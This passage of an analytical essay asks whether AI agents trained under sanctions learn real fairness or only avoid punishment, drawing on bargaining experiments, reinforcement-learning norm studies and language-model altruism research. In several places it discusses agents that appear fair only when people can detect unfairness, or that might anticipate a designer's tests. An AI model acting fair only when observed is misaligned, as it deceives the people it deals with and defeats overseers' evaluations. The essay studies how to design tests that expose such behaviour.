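Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether incentives to cooperate create a lasting habit. They had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. In one group, each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after each round. A player gained 1 unit by defecting against a cooperator and could expect to lose 21 if the partner then stopped cooperating. In the other group, the chance of continuing was one in eight, the gain was 2 and the expected loss was about 0.43. People mostly cooperated in the first group and mostly defected in the second.

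Everyone then played one-shot games anonymously. As dictators, people from the cooperative group gave 22.7 per cent of the sum, compared with 9.5 per cent in the other group. Fear of refusal can't explain this difference, and neither can income, because Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted the starting sums to make earnings similar. When they repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and recipients who had played no earlier games, dictators from the two groups gave 27.4 and 16.5 per cent respectively. In a further experiment, people from the cooperative games were more likely to pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person.

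This is good evidence that behaviour learned under one set of incentives can carry over to another. However, the study compares the two groups only with each other, so some of the difference may come from people who became less generous after repeated defection. The tests also came immediately afterwards, and even the cooperative group gave less than half of an equal share.

The effect was concentrated among people who missed at least one of three puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. Among the 31 people who got all three right, there was no significant difference, though a real one could easily go undetected in a group that small. Peysakhovich and Rand suggest that people acquire a quick default response, which they can override by thinking about the situation they are in. If an artificial agent's fairness were a default of this kind, giving the agent more time to plan might remove it.

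Punishment can also weaken a motive that people already have. Gneezy and Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have started to treat extra time as something they could buy, which fits Baum and colleagues' description of a norm becoming a price. Fehr and Rockenbach reported in 2003 that people in a trust game returned less money when the investor threatened to fine them for returning too little.

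Economists call this crowding out, and it does not always happen. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, even fines too small to make cooperation profitable significantly increased it. One suggested explanation is that the fines drew attention to bad behaviour. But those fines were still in force, and the day-care result is troubling mainly because of what happened after the fines ended. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) withdrew the incentives in a public goods game and found that contributions did not immediately fall to the level of groups that had never had any. Monetary sanctions produced the highest contributions while they were in force, but the effects of rewards persisted much more strongly.

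On this evidence, a designer might prefer rewarding fair treatment to punishing unfair treatment, even if punishment gets better results during training. But the comparison may not apply to machines. Lefebvre and Stenger interpret the lasting effect of rewards as a kind of delayed reciprocity, and a simple learning algorithm has no gratitude or resentment that could last beyond training.

People can also learn about a norm from being punished. *Punish and Voice* found that punishment increased cooperation when it was combined with a message about the norm, and explained the results with simulated people who respond both to their own payoff and to how salient the norm is. A reinforcement learner that receives a numerical penalty learns only how much reward it has lost. Punishment can crowd out only a motive that already exists, so a learner that starts from random settings has none to lose.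 But a language model that already tends to share might become less fair if further training taught it to treat unfairness as a loss of reward.

### Learning agents under sanctions

The Q-learners in *Decoding fairness* reached equal splits with no fairness term in their reward, but Zheng and colleagues report no test in which responders could no longer refuse offers after training. Their settings allow a rough calculation for a player that always proposes. Once an equal split is established, the proposer's estimate of the long-term value of offering half is 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5, where 0.9 is the discount factor. If it offers 30 per cent, the responder refuses, and the proposer earns nothing that round before returning to offering half. The value of the lower offer is therefore 0.9 × 5, or 4.5.

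Without the veto, the low offer would immediately earn 0.7, and its true value would be at least 5.2. Each time the player tries the offer, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the new value, so the estimate would pass 5 on the twelfth try. But the player tries low offers only by chance, about once in 300 rounds, so it would go on offering half for roughly 3,600 rounds. To someone who watched the first thousand, it would seem to have a lasting commitment to fairness, when it just hadn't learned that it could keep more.

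Showing the player whether the responder had a veto would create a different problem. If the player had never encountered a round without a veto, its estimates for that situation would still have their random starting values, so in its first such round it would be equally likely to offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent. The average offer of 53 per cent would look generous but would not be evidence of a fairness motive. A neural network would carry over more from its training, and what it carried over would depend on the features it had learned to use.

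Some learned cooperation would last only until the agent first defected by accident. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes learners that sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by repeating actions that bring high rewards and changing those that don't. If such a learner met a partner who always cooperates, it would cooperate too, until it defected by chance, got a higher reward and kept defecting.

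Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) also trained agents to enforce norms, in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Groups of eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, and an agent that ate it began to earn only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. In some populations this berry was taboo. The other agents saw anyone who ate it change colour, and whoever punished the offender made a net gain of 15 points while the offender lost 35. The environment thus rewarded agents for punishing, whereas people in laboratory experiments often punish at a loss to themselves.

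The agents became good at punishing offenders before they learned to avoid the taboo berry, which was poisonous. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid it. When a second, harmless berry was also taboo, agents late in training ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many were forbidden. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra rule gave agents more practice at punishing and more experience of being punished.

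The populations without a taboo had never had one, so they do not show what happens when punishment stops. The harmless berry would make a good test, because avoiding it has no benefit once punishment ends, whereas an agent that kept avoiding the poisonous berry might be protecting its later earnings. During training, a 35-point penalty makes a 4-point berry not worth eating if the chance of punishment is above about 11 per cent. If agents still avoided the harmless berry long after that chance had fallen to zero, they would have acquired a habit of compliance, but not yet a fairness motive, because a food taboo does not require an agent to compare its payoff with anyone else's.

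Penalties can also fail to produce compliance. *NormGym* (2026) trained two kinds of neural network by deep Q-learning. The agents received a penalty of 20 for breaking a norm they had to infer and a reward of 10 for each advance towards a goal. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which agents succeeded in a layout they had seen in training.

| Network and training | Completed the task | Completed it and followed the norm |
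|---|---|---|
| MLP, no penalties | 100.0 | 6.7 |
| MLP, penalties | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| CNN, no penalties | 98.3 | 8.7 |
| CNN, penalties | 16.0 | 12.7 |

With penalties, the agents followed the norm in at least three-quarters of the tasks they completed, but they completed very few, possibly because they spent much of their time waiting. An agent that bargains with people might likewise learn to avoid deals instead of offering fair ones. The agents without norm penalties were again trained separately, and also without a penalty for collisions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm penalty.

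Agents can learn what a norm requires without any sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents follow them. The experiments assumed that agents would comply with the rules they inferred, and left open what would motivate them to do so. The experiments also had no sanctions to remove, so none of these studies had agents learn under punishment and then tested them after it ended.

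### A training set-up that could separate the outcomes

An experimenter could train four groups of neural-network agents to divide 10 units. In the first group, every partner can refuse. In the second, a fifth of partners cannot, and a red light identifies them. In the third, no partner can refuse, which shows how much agents give without ever having faced punishment. Agents in these three groups are rewarded only for their own payoffs. The fourth group has a guilt term with a β of 0.6, to check that the test can detect a known fairness motive.

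The experimenter then introduces a sign of powerlessness that no agent has seen, such as a missing reject button. A program fixes the split at 9 to 1 for some practice rounds, so that the agents can learn what the sign means without being rewarded for choosing an unfair split. With the split still fixed, each agent then chooses between a partner with the new sign and one who can refuse. This choice tests whether the agent understands the sign rather than what its motive is, because a selfish agent and an agent with a β of 0.6 will both pick the powerless partner if they understand it. The agent with a β of 0.6 expects a reward of 4.2 from that partner and 0.63 from one who accepts such offers only 15 per cent of the time.

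Finally, the experimenter stops all learning and lets the agents choose their own offers. The table gives the expected offers for agents from the red-light group, assuming they treat an unfamiliar sign like an ordinary partner until they know what it means.

| What the agent learned | Partner can refuse | Red light | New sign, not understood | New sign, understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To predict punishment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
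| To be fair, except under a red light | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A mixture | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

The outcomes differ only in the last column. Without the check on understanding, an experimenter could mistake ignorance for fairness. Comparing the red-light group with the group that faced only vetoes would also show whether a few cases without punishment are enough to stop a lasting tendency from forming.

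An offer of 4 in the last column could still come from a habit of handing over 4 units. The experimenter could check by giving the partner 4 units beforehand. An agent with a β of 0.6 would then give only 3, as in the earlier example, while an agent with the habit would still give 4. Raising the sum to 1,000 would test whether the agent had learned a fixed penalty for unfairness. If it had, the larger gain should outweigh the penalty and lead it to make an unfair offer.

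The results would apply to the networks and training methods in the experiment but might not apply to others, because inductive bias can differ between them. Chance may also affect the outcome for any one network and method, so the experimenter would need to train many agents from different random starting points. Even if none of 20 agents stayed fair, the true proportion that would stay fair could be as high as about 14 per cent.

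Baum and colleagues say that scoring behaviour nobody observes is a contradiction in terms. This experiment avoids the contradiction because the experimenter can still watch the agent after the partner loses the power to punish. That design is adequate for simple agents that know nothing of the experimenter. A more capable agent might expect its designer to punish it on the partner's behalf, and if the designer keeps only the agents that pass, the test becomes part of their training.

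A positive result would also apply only to the agent as it was when learning stopped. If the agent keeps learning from its own payoff, each unit it gives to a powerless partner reduces its reward by one unit, so further training will tend to remove the behaviour seen in the test.

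## Whether fair outcomes show more than imitation

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant denies that this shows a principle of honesty, because fixed prices are also good for business. He contrasts the shopkeeper's self-interest with treating others well because one enjoys it or because one thinks it is right. Kant gives moral credit only for the last of these motives, so he would have given none to either agent. The punishment-anticipating agent is in the shopkeeper's position, while the inequity-averse agent is more like someone who enjoys being kind, since fairness raises its reward directly.

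A designer can use the distinction without accepting Kant's view of moral worth. An agent that produces fair outcomes may also have a stable disposition to produce them, even when nothing forces it to, and it may respond to the reasons that make an outcome fair, such as who did the work or who needs the money. Researchers who test language models similarly distinguish moral performance, which is acceptable output, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce it for appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits this distinction to Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem" in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it.

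The punishment-anticipating agent produces fair outcomes wherever people refuse unfair ones, though its only stable disposition is to increase its own payoff. It can track people's reasons well because those reasons affect what they refuse. It offers 8 units out of 10 to someone who did most of the work and would refuse anything less, but it would offer the same to someone who refused out of arrogance. An inequity-averse agent with strong enough guilt has a stable disposition to be fair, but it responds to only one reason, the gap between payoffs. An agent that imitates human offers may be fair only in situations that resemble its training data.

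### Fairness that only has to look fair

People can't refuse an offer as unfair unless they can see that it is. An agent that wants to avoid refusals therefore has a reason to look fair, but it has a reason to be fair only when the other person can tell the difference.

Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, tested whether proposers were fair or only appeared to be. People bargained over 100 chips that were worth different amounts of money to each player, and the experiment varied who knew the values. In one version, which Fehr and Schmidt (2000) describe in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*, a chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. To split the money equally, the proposer had to give the responder 75 chips, but could offer 50 to a responder who did not know the values and appear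 perfectly fair. Kagel and colleagues found that offers generally reflected a self-serving definition of fairness.

The two designs respond to this opportunity differently. Suppose each of the 100 chips is worth 2 units to the agent and 1 to the person, so their payoffs are equal when the person gets about 67 chips. The people are the strict ones from the earlier examples, and they judge an offer by their share of the money if they know what the chips are worth, and by their share of the chips if they don't. The table shows how many chips each agent would offer.

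| Agent | Person knows the values | Person does not know | Person cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 57 | 40 | 0 |
| Guilt, β = 0.6 | 67 | 50 | 0 |
| Guilt, β = 0.7 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Habit of offering half the chips | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A chip is worth twice as much to the agent as to the person, so the self-interested agent's offer of 40 chips looks like 40 per cent of the total but is worth only a quarter of the money. The agent with a β of 0.6 is more surprising, because it would share equally in an ordinary dictator game. With chips valued this way, guilt alone would make it give only if its β were above two-thirds. It offers half the chips and keeps twice as much money as the person gets.

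People also differ in how they use hidden information. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) first asked 108 students to choose between ways of dividing points with a stranger, such as 500 each, or 560 for themselves and 300 for the stranger. They classified 65 as prosocial and 38 as self-interested. All of them then made an offer from 100 chips that were worth twice as much to them as to the recipient.

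The self-interested students offered an average of 57.9 chips when the recipient knew the values and 43.5 when the recipient did not. The prosocial students offered 59.1 and 55.6, and the difference between their two offers was not statistically significant. A test in which everyone knew the values would not have separated the two groups. Even the prosocial students offered well under the 67 chips that would have equalized the money.

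The self-interested students might have thought that an unfair offer does little harm if the recipient never finds out. Van Dijk and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, in which recipients knew everything but a refusal reduced both shares by only 10 per cent. Self-interested students offered 31.7 chips, although they expected the recipient to be dissatisfied. They offered 45.8 when a refusal left both players with nothing. Prosocial students offered 44.8 and 48.4 in the same two conditions. Anticipated punishment cannot fully explain the self-interested students' offers, however. A proposer who offers nothing keeps at least 90 chips even after a refusal, so a purely selfish one would never offer more than 10.

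Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2025), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, found a similar pattern in a simulated market with 374 people. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer who valued a good at 70 or 90 units offered a price to a seller whose cost was 10 or 30. Buyers who knew the seller's cost and valued the good at 90 offered 6.8 units less when the seller did not know their value. Their offers were then similar to those of buyers who valued it at 70. Sellers also overestimated how often low offers came from buyers with the lower value.

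In the last ten rounds, the buyer came out ahead by an average of 10.2 per cent of the available gain when both sides knew everything, and by 20.6 per cent when only the buyer did. The rejection rates were similar, at 11.8 and 10.6 per cent. An overseer who judged an agent's fairness by how often people refused its offers could therefore miss a doubling of the inequality.

### What people judge besides the division

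An inequity-averse agent with a high enough β would not exploit the hidden values, but its measure of fairness is still narrower than most people's. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, a responder with an α above one-third rejects an offer of 2 units out of 10, whoever made it and whatever else they could have offered.

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, tested whether the source of an offer matters to people. According to Fehr and Schmidt, responders accepted considerably smaller offers from a random device than from a proposer who stood to gain, but they did not do the same for a neutral third party. The third-party result is puzzling if people reject low offers only to punish greed. The design also had flaws. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, point out that responders facing a human proposer also had to decide what they would offer in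 that role, while those facing the random device did not. In another version, the experimenters secretly made the offers themselves, and some participants may have noticed.

Varying the alternative to an offer provides a cleaner test. In a mini-ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between only two splits. One gives the proposer 8 units and the responder 2, and the experimenters vary the other. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) found that the rejection rate for the 8–2 split depended on the alternative. The split seems greedy from someone who could have divided the sum equally, but less so from someone whose only alternative was to keep all 10 units. The Fehr–Schmidt function can't explain the difference, because accepting the 8–2 split leads to the same payoffs whatever the alternative was, and so does rejecting it.

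People also reject offers when doing so can't reduce inequality. In another experiment by the same researchers, which Fehr and Schmidt summarize, rejecting an 8–2 split took 2 units from each player, leaving 6 and 0. The gap stayed at 6 units, so an inequity-averse responder would always accept. Nineteen per cent rejected the split anyway, compared with 56 per cent when a rejection left both players with nothing. Roughly a third of ordinary rejections may therefore come from a wish to punish rather than to narrow the gap.

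In their 2008 experiment, Falk and colleagues gave two players 12 points each. Player A could take up to 6 points from player B or give up to 6, which the experimenters tripled. B could then reward A, or give up points to take away three times as many from A. A chose the move in some pairs, while in others the experimenters rolled dice in front of B to decide it, with odds copied from earlier human choices. When the dice decided, 30 per cent of the B players behaved selfishly, neither rewarding nor punishing A, compared with none when A decided. B players still responded weakly to the dice on average, so people seem to care about both outcomes and intentions.

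Falk and colleagues observe that politicians and business leaders often say "there is no alternative" because people are less inclined to blame someone who had no choice. An agent that only anticipates punishment would have a reason to make its unfair offers look forced if it learned this from its acceptance data.

A self-interested agent might also earn more by never finding out what a deal costs the other side. Kagel and colleagues found that responders were more likely to reject an unequal division if the proposer had clearly intended it. In the market experiment, high-cost sellers who did not know the buyer's value were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given price when the buyer did not know their costs either. When sellers were fully informed, buyers averaged 53.8 per cent of the available gain if they did not know the seller's cost and 49.2 per cent if they did. Huang and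 colleagues conclude that buyers facing fully informed sellers have an incentive to remain uninformed.

### Whether giving and refusing share a motive

A designer who wants an agent to share people's fairness motive assumes that people have only one. If they do, those who reject unfair offers should also tend to be generous. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, tested this by comparing rejections with behaviour in dictator games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. They found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and any of the prosocial behaviours they measured. Participants' answers afterwards suggested that they rejected low offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

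In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) started instead with adults who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life. These adults rejected unfair offers no more often than other people did. Either study could have missed a weak link, but a strong one seems unlikely. In Falk and colleagues' dice experiment, when player A chose freely, 40 per cent of B players both rewarded kind moves and punished unkind ones. Another 21 per cent only rewarded, and 15 per cent only punished.

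Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, offer a model of these differences. A person in the model has an envy term α and a weight κ on what would happen if everyone used their strategy, the same Kantian idea that Lu and colleagues used to fine-tune a language model. People choose an offer and a minimum acceptable offer before learning which role they will play. If they value each unit of money equally, the least they accept out of 10 units is

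10α/(1 − κ + 2α),

provided that they would offer at least that much themselves. With an α of 0.5, the minimum is 2.5 units when κ is zero and about 2.9 when κ is 0.25. When α is zero, the minimum is also zero for any κ below 1. Moral concern can raise the minimum of someone who already minds being behind, but can't make anyone else refuse a positive offer.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call α spite, and conclude that spite is both necessary and sufficient for rejecting positive offers. The word suggests more than they prove, because in their model it means disliking being behind, which is the ordinary envy term. The conclusion also depends heavily on the formula having no term for reciprocity, which leaves α as the only thing that can make a person with a κ below 1 turn down money. The model doesn't account for someone who rejects an 8–2 split because the proposer could have offered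 5–5.

Their analysis of data from an earlier experiment is more informative. They sorted the participants into three types and predicted how each would play. Two of the types would reject low offers, but as dictators one would give nothing and the other a substantial share. Their predicted rejection thresholds were lower than those in previous experiments, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. In the same data, the best single estimate of the guilt term for the whole group was zero, while the estimates for α and κ were positive. Another experiment found a guilt term for the whole group, so this estimate does not show that people lack guilt.

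The most useful implication for a designer is that human generosity doesn't seem to require a willingness to refuse unfair offers. Guilt and envy are then separate motives, and an agent with guilt but no envy resembles some people more than others, which is probably the most any agent with one fixed reward can do.

### Generosity inside language models

Language models often share equally even when the other side cannot refuse. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models, all now superseded, play a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum. They wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each up to ten times per condition. They also tried eight variations each of the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before a user's request). Most models usually split the sum equally,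 which is more than people tend to give.

Some models were less consistent than this suggests. Several became noticeably more generous when given the system prompt of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The two mean the same thing, so at least some of Gemini's generosity was a response to wording. DeepSeek's own model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from an even split. This is evidence of stability, but a model that had simply learned "half" as the safe answer would be just as stable. Each model also extracted the figures from its own answers, which could have introduced errors.

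Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internal workings of a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it 100 units to divide and told it that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, changing only that word. It gave away 49.1 per cent as a generous decision maker, 22.1 per cent as a selfish one, and 46.4 per cent when they specified neither. They calculated these figures from the probabilities the model assigned to different answers.

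To find out what changed inside the model, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that are easier to interpret. They selected the 2,048 features that best distinguished the two conditions and did so consistently across eight other versions of the prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features associated with multi-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference between the two prompts. Replacing 327 features associated with more direct judgements reduced it by only 1.0 point. The features therefore helped cause the model's choices.

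The researchers also combined the two groups of features into a single adjustment, which they could apply in either direction without calling the model generous or selfish. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money, but it invested 43.2 per cent when they pushed it towards generosity and 2.8 per cent when they pushed it towards selfishness. The adjustment also shifted its choices in public goods and ultimatum games, but had a negligible effect on three arithmetic puzzles. An agent that had only memorized an answer to the dictator game would probably not have changed so consistently across games.

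In the ultimatum game, the generous adjustment raised both the model's offers and the minimum it would accept. Yamagishi and colleagues, by contrast, found no connection between giving and refusing in people. Perhaps the adjustment strengthens a general idea of an equal split, which would affect both roles. Among the features connected with strategy, the ones Zhang and colleagues classed as fairness features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely.

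None of this rules out imitation. The researchers found the features by asking the model to play a generous or selfish character, and a model that only imitates a character must also represent that character. Their evidence suggests that the model reuses the same internal mechanisms in different games, but not that it would respond to the reasons for sharing. They acknowledge that the features may be only part of what produces the model's choices, and they studied only one model, which is much less capable than current ones.

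A model's explanations are unlikely to show whether its fair offers are more than imitation, because *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found mature moral language in all 13 models it tested, including some whose choices did not match it. Tests can also be too easy. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that language models generally reasoned better than non-expert people about standard moral scenarios, but argues that these scenarios point out the morally relevant facts in advance. A harder test would hide the different values of the chips among irrelevant details. A model that responds to reasons should find the difference and offer more than 50 chips, while one that has only learned to split things equally would offer 50.

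### Whether the motive matters if the behaviour is reliable

A defender of the punishment-anticipating design can reply that the shopkeeper's motive makes no difference to the child, who pays the right price. Likewise, if an agent always treats people fairly, they lose nothing by its lack of principle. This is true of such an agent, and if people could be certain that an agent would behave fairly in every situation, they would have little practical reason to ask about its motive.

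But testers learn only about the kinds of situation they try. After 1,000 fair offers and no unfair ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that the agent is unfair in less than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases. That figure doesn't cover kinds of case missing from the test, such as offers to someone who doesn't know what the chips are worth. In the chip example, the agents with a β of 0.6 and 0.7 both offer 67 chips to people who know the values, however many times anyone tests them. Someone who knew their reward functions could predict that the agent with a β of 0.6 would offer only 50 chips to an uninformed person and nothing to a powerless one.

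Testers usually have to infer a model's motive from its behaviour, so they still need tests. Knowing the likely motives helps them choose tests in which those motives would lead to different choices. A motive is also useful for prediction only if it lasts. If a model's generosity depends on whether its instructions contain "BTC" or "Bitcoin", its generosity yesterday is of little use in predicting what it will do tomorrow.

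People seem to judge one another in this way. In 2016, Jordan and colleagues reported that people trust someone more if they agree to help without checking what it will cost. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* repeated the finding in five experiments, but did not find the same benefit for people who punish without considering the cost. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had people play a dictator game and then a trust game, and told only some of them in advance that their first choice might matter later. A generous choice won more trust if the person had not known this and could not lie about the choice.

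How much good an act does may matter less than what it shows about the person. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a mathematical model in which people earn trust by contributing to a common project, because their willingness to give something up is evidence that they will return favours later. The amount of good the contribution does has no effect on that trust.

People may still benefit from being uncalculating. Jordan and colleagues also found that people were more likely to help without checking the cost when others could see how they decided. A punishment-anticipating agent whose decision process was visible would likewise have a selfish reason to stop checking. But people usually can't see whether a machine has calculated, so the agent would gain little trust unless its designer removed its access to the cost and let others verify the change.
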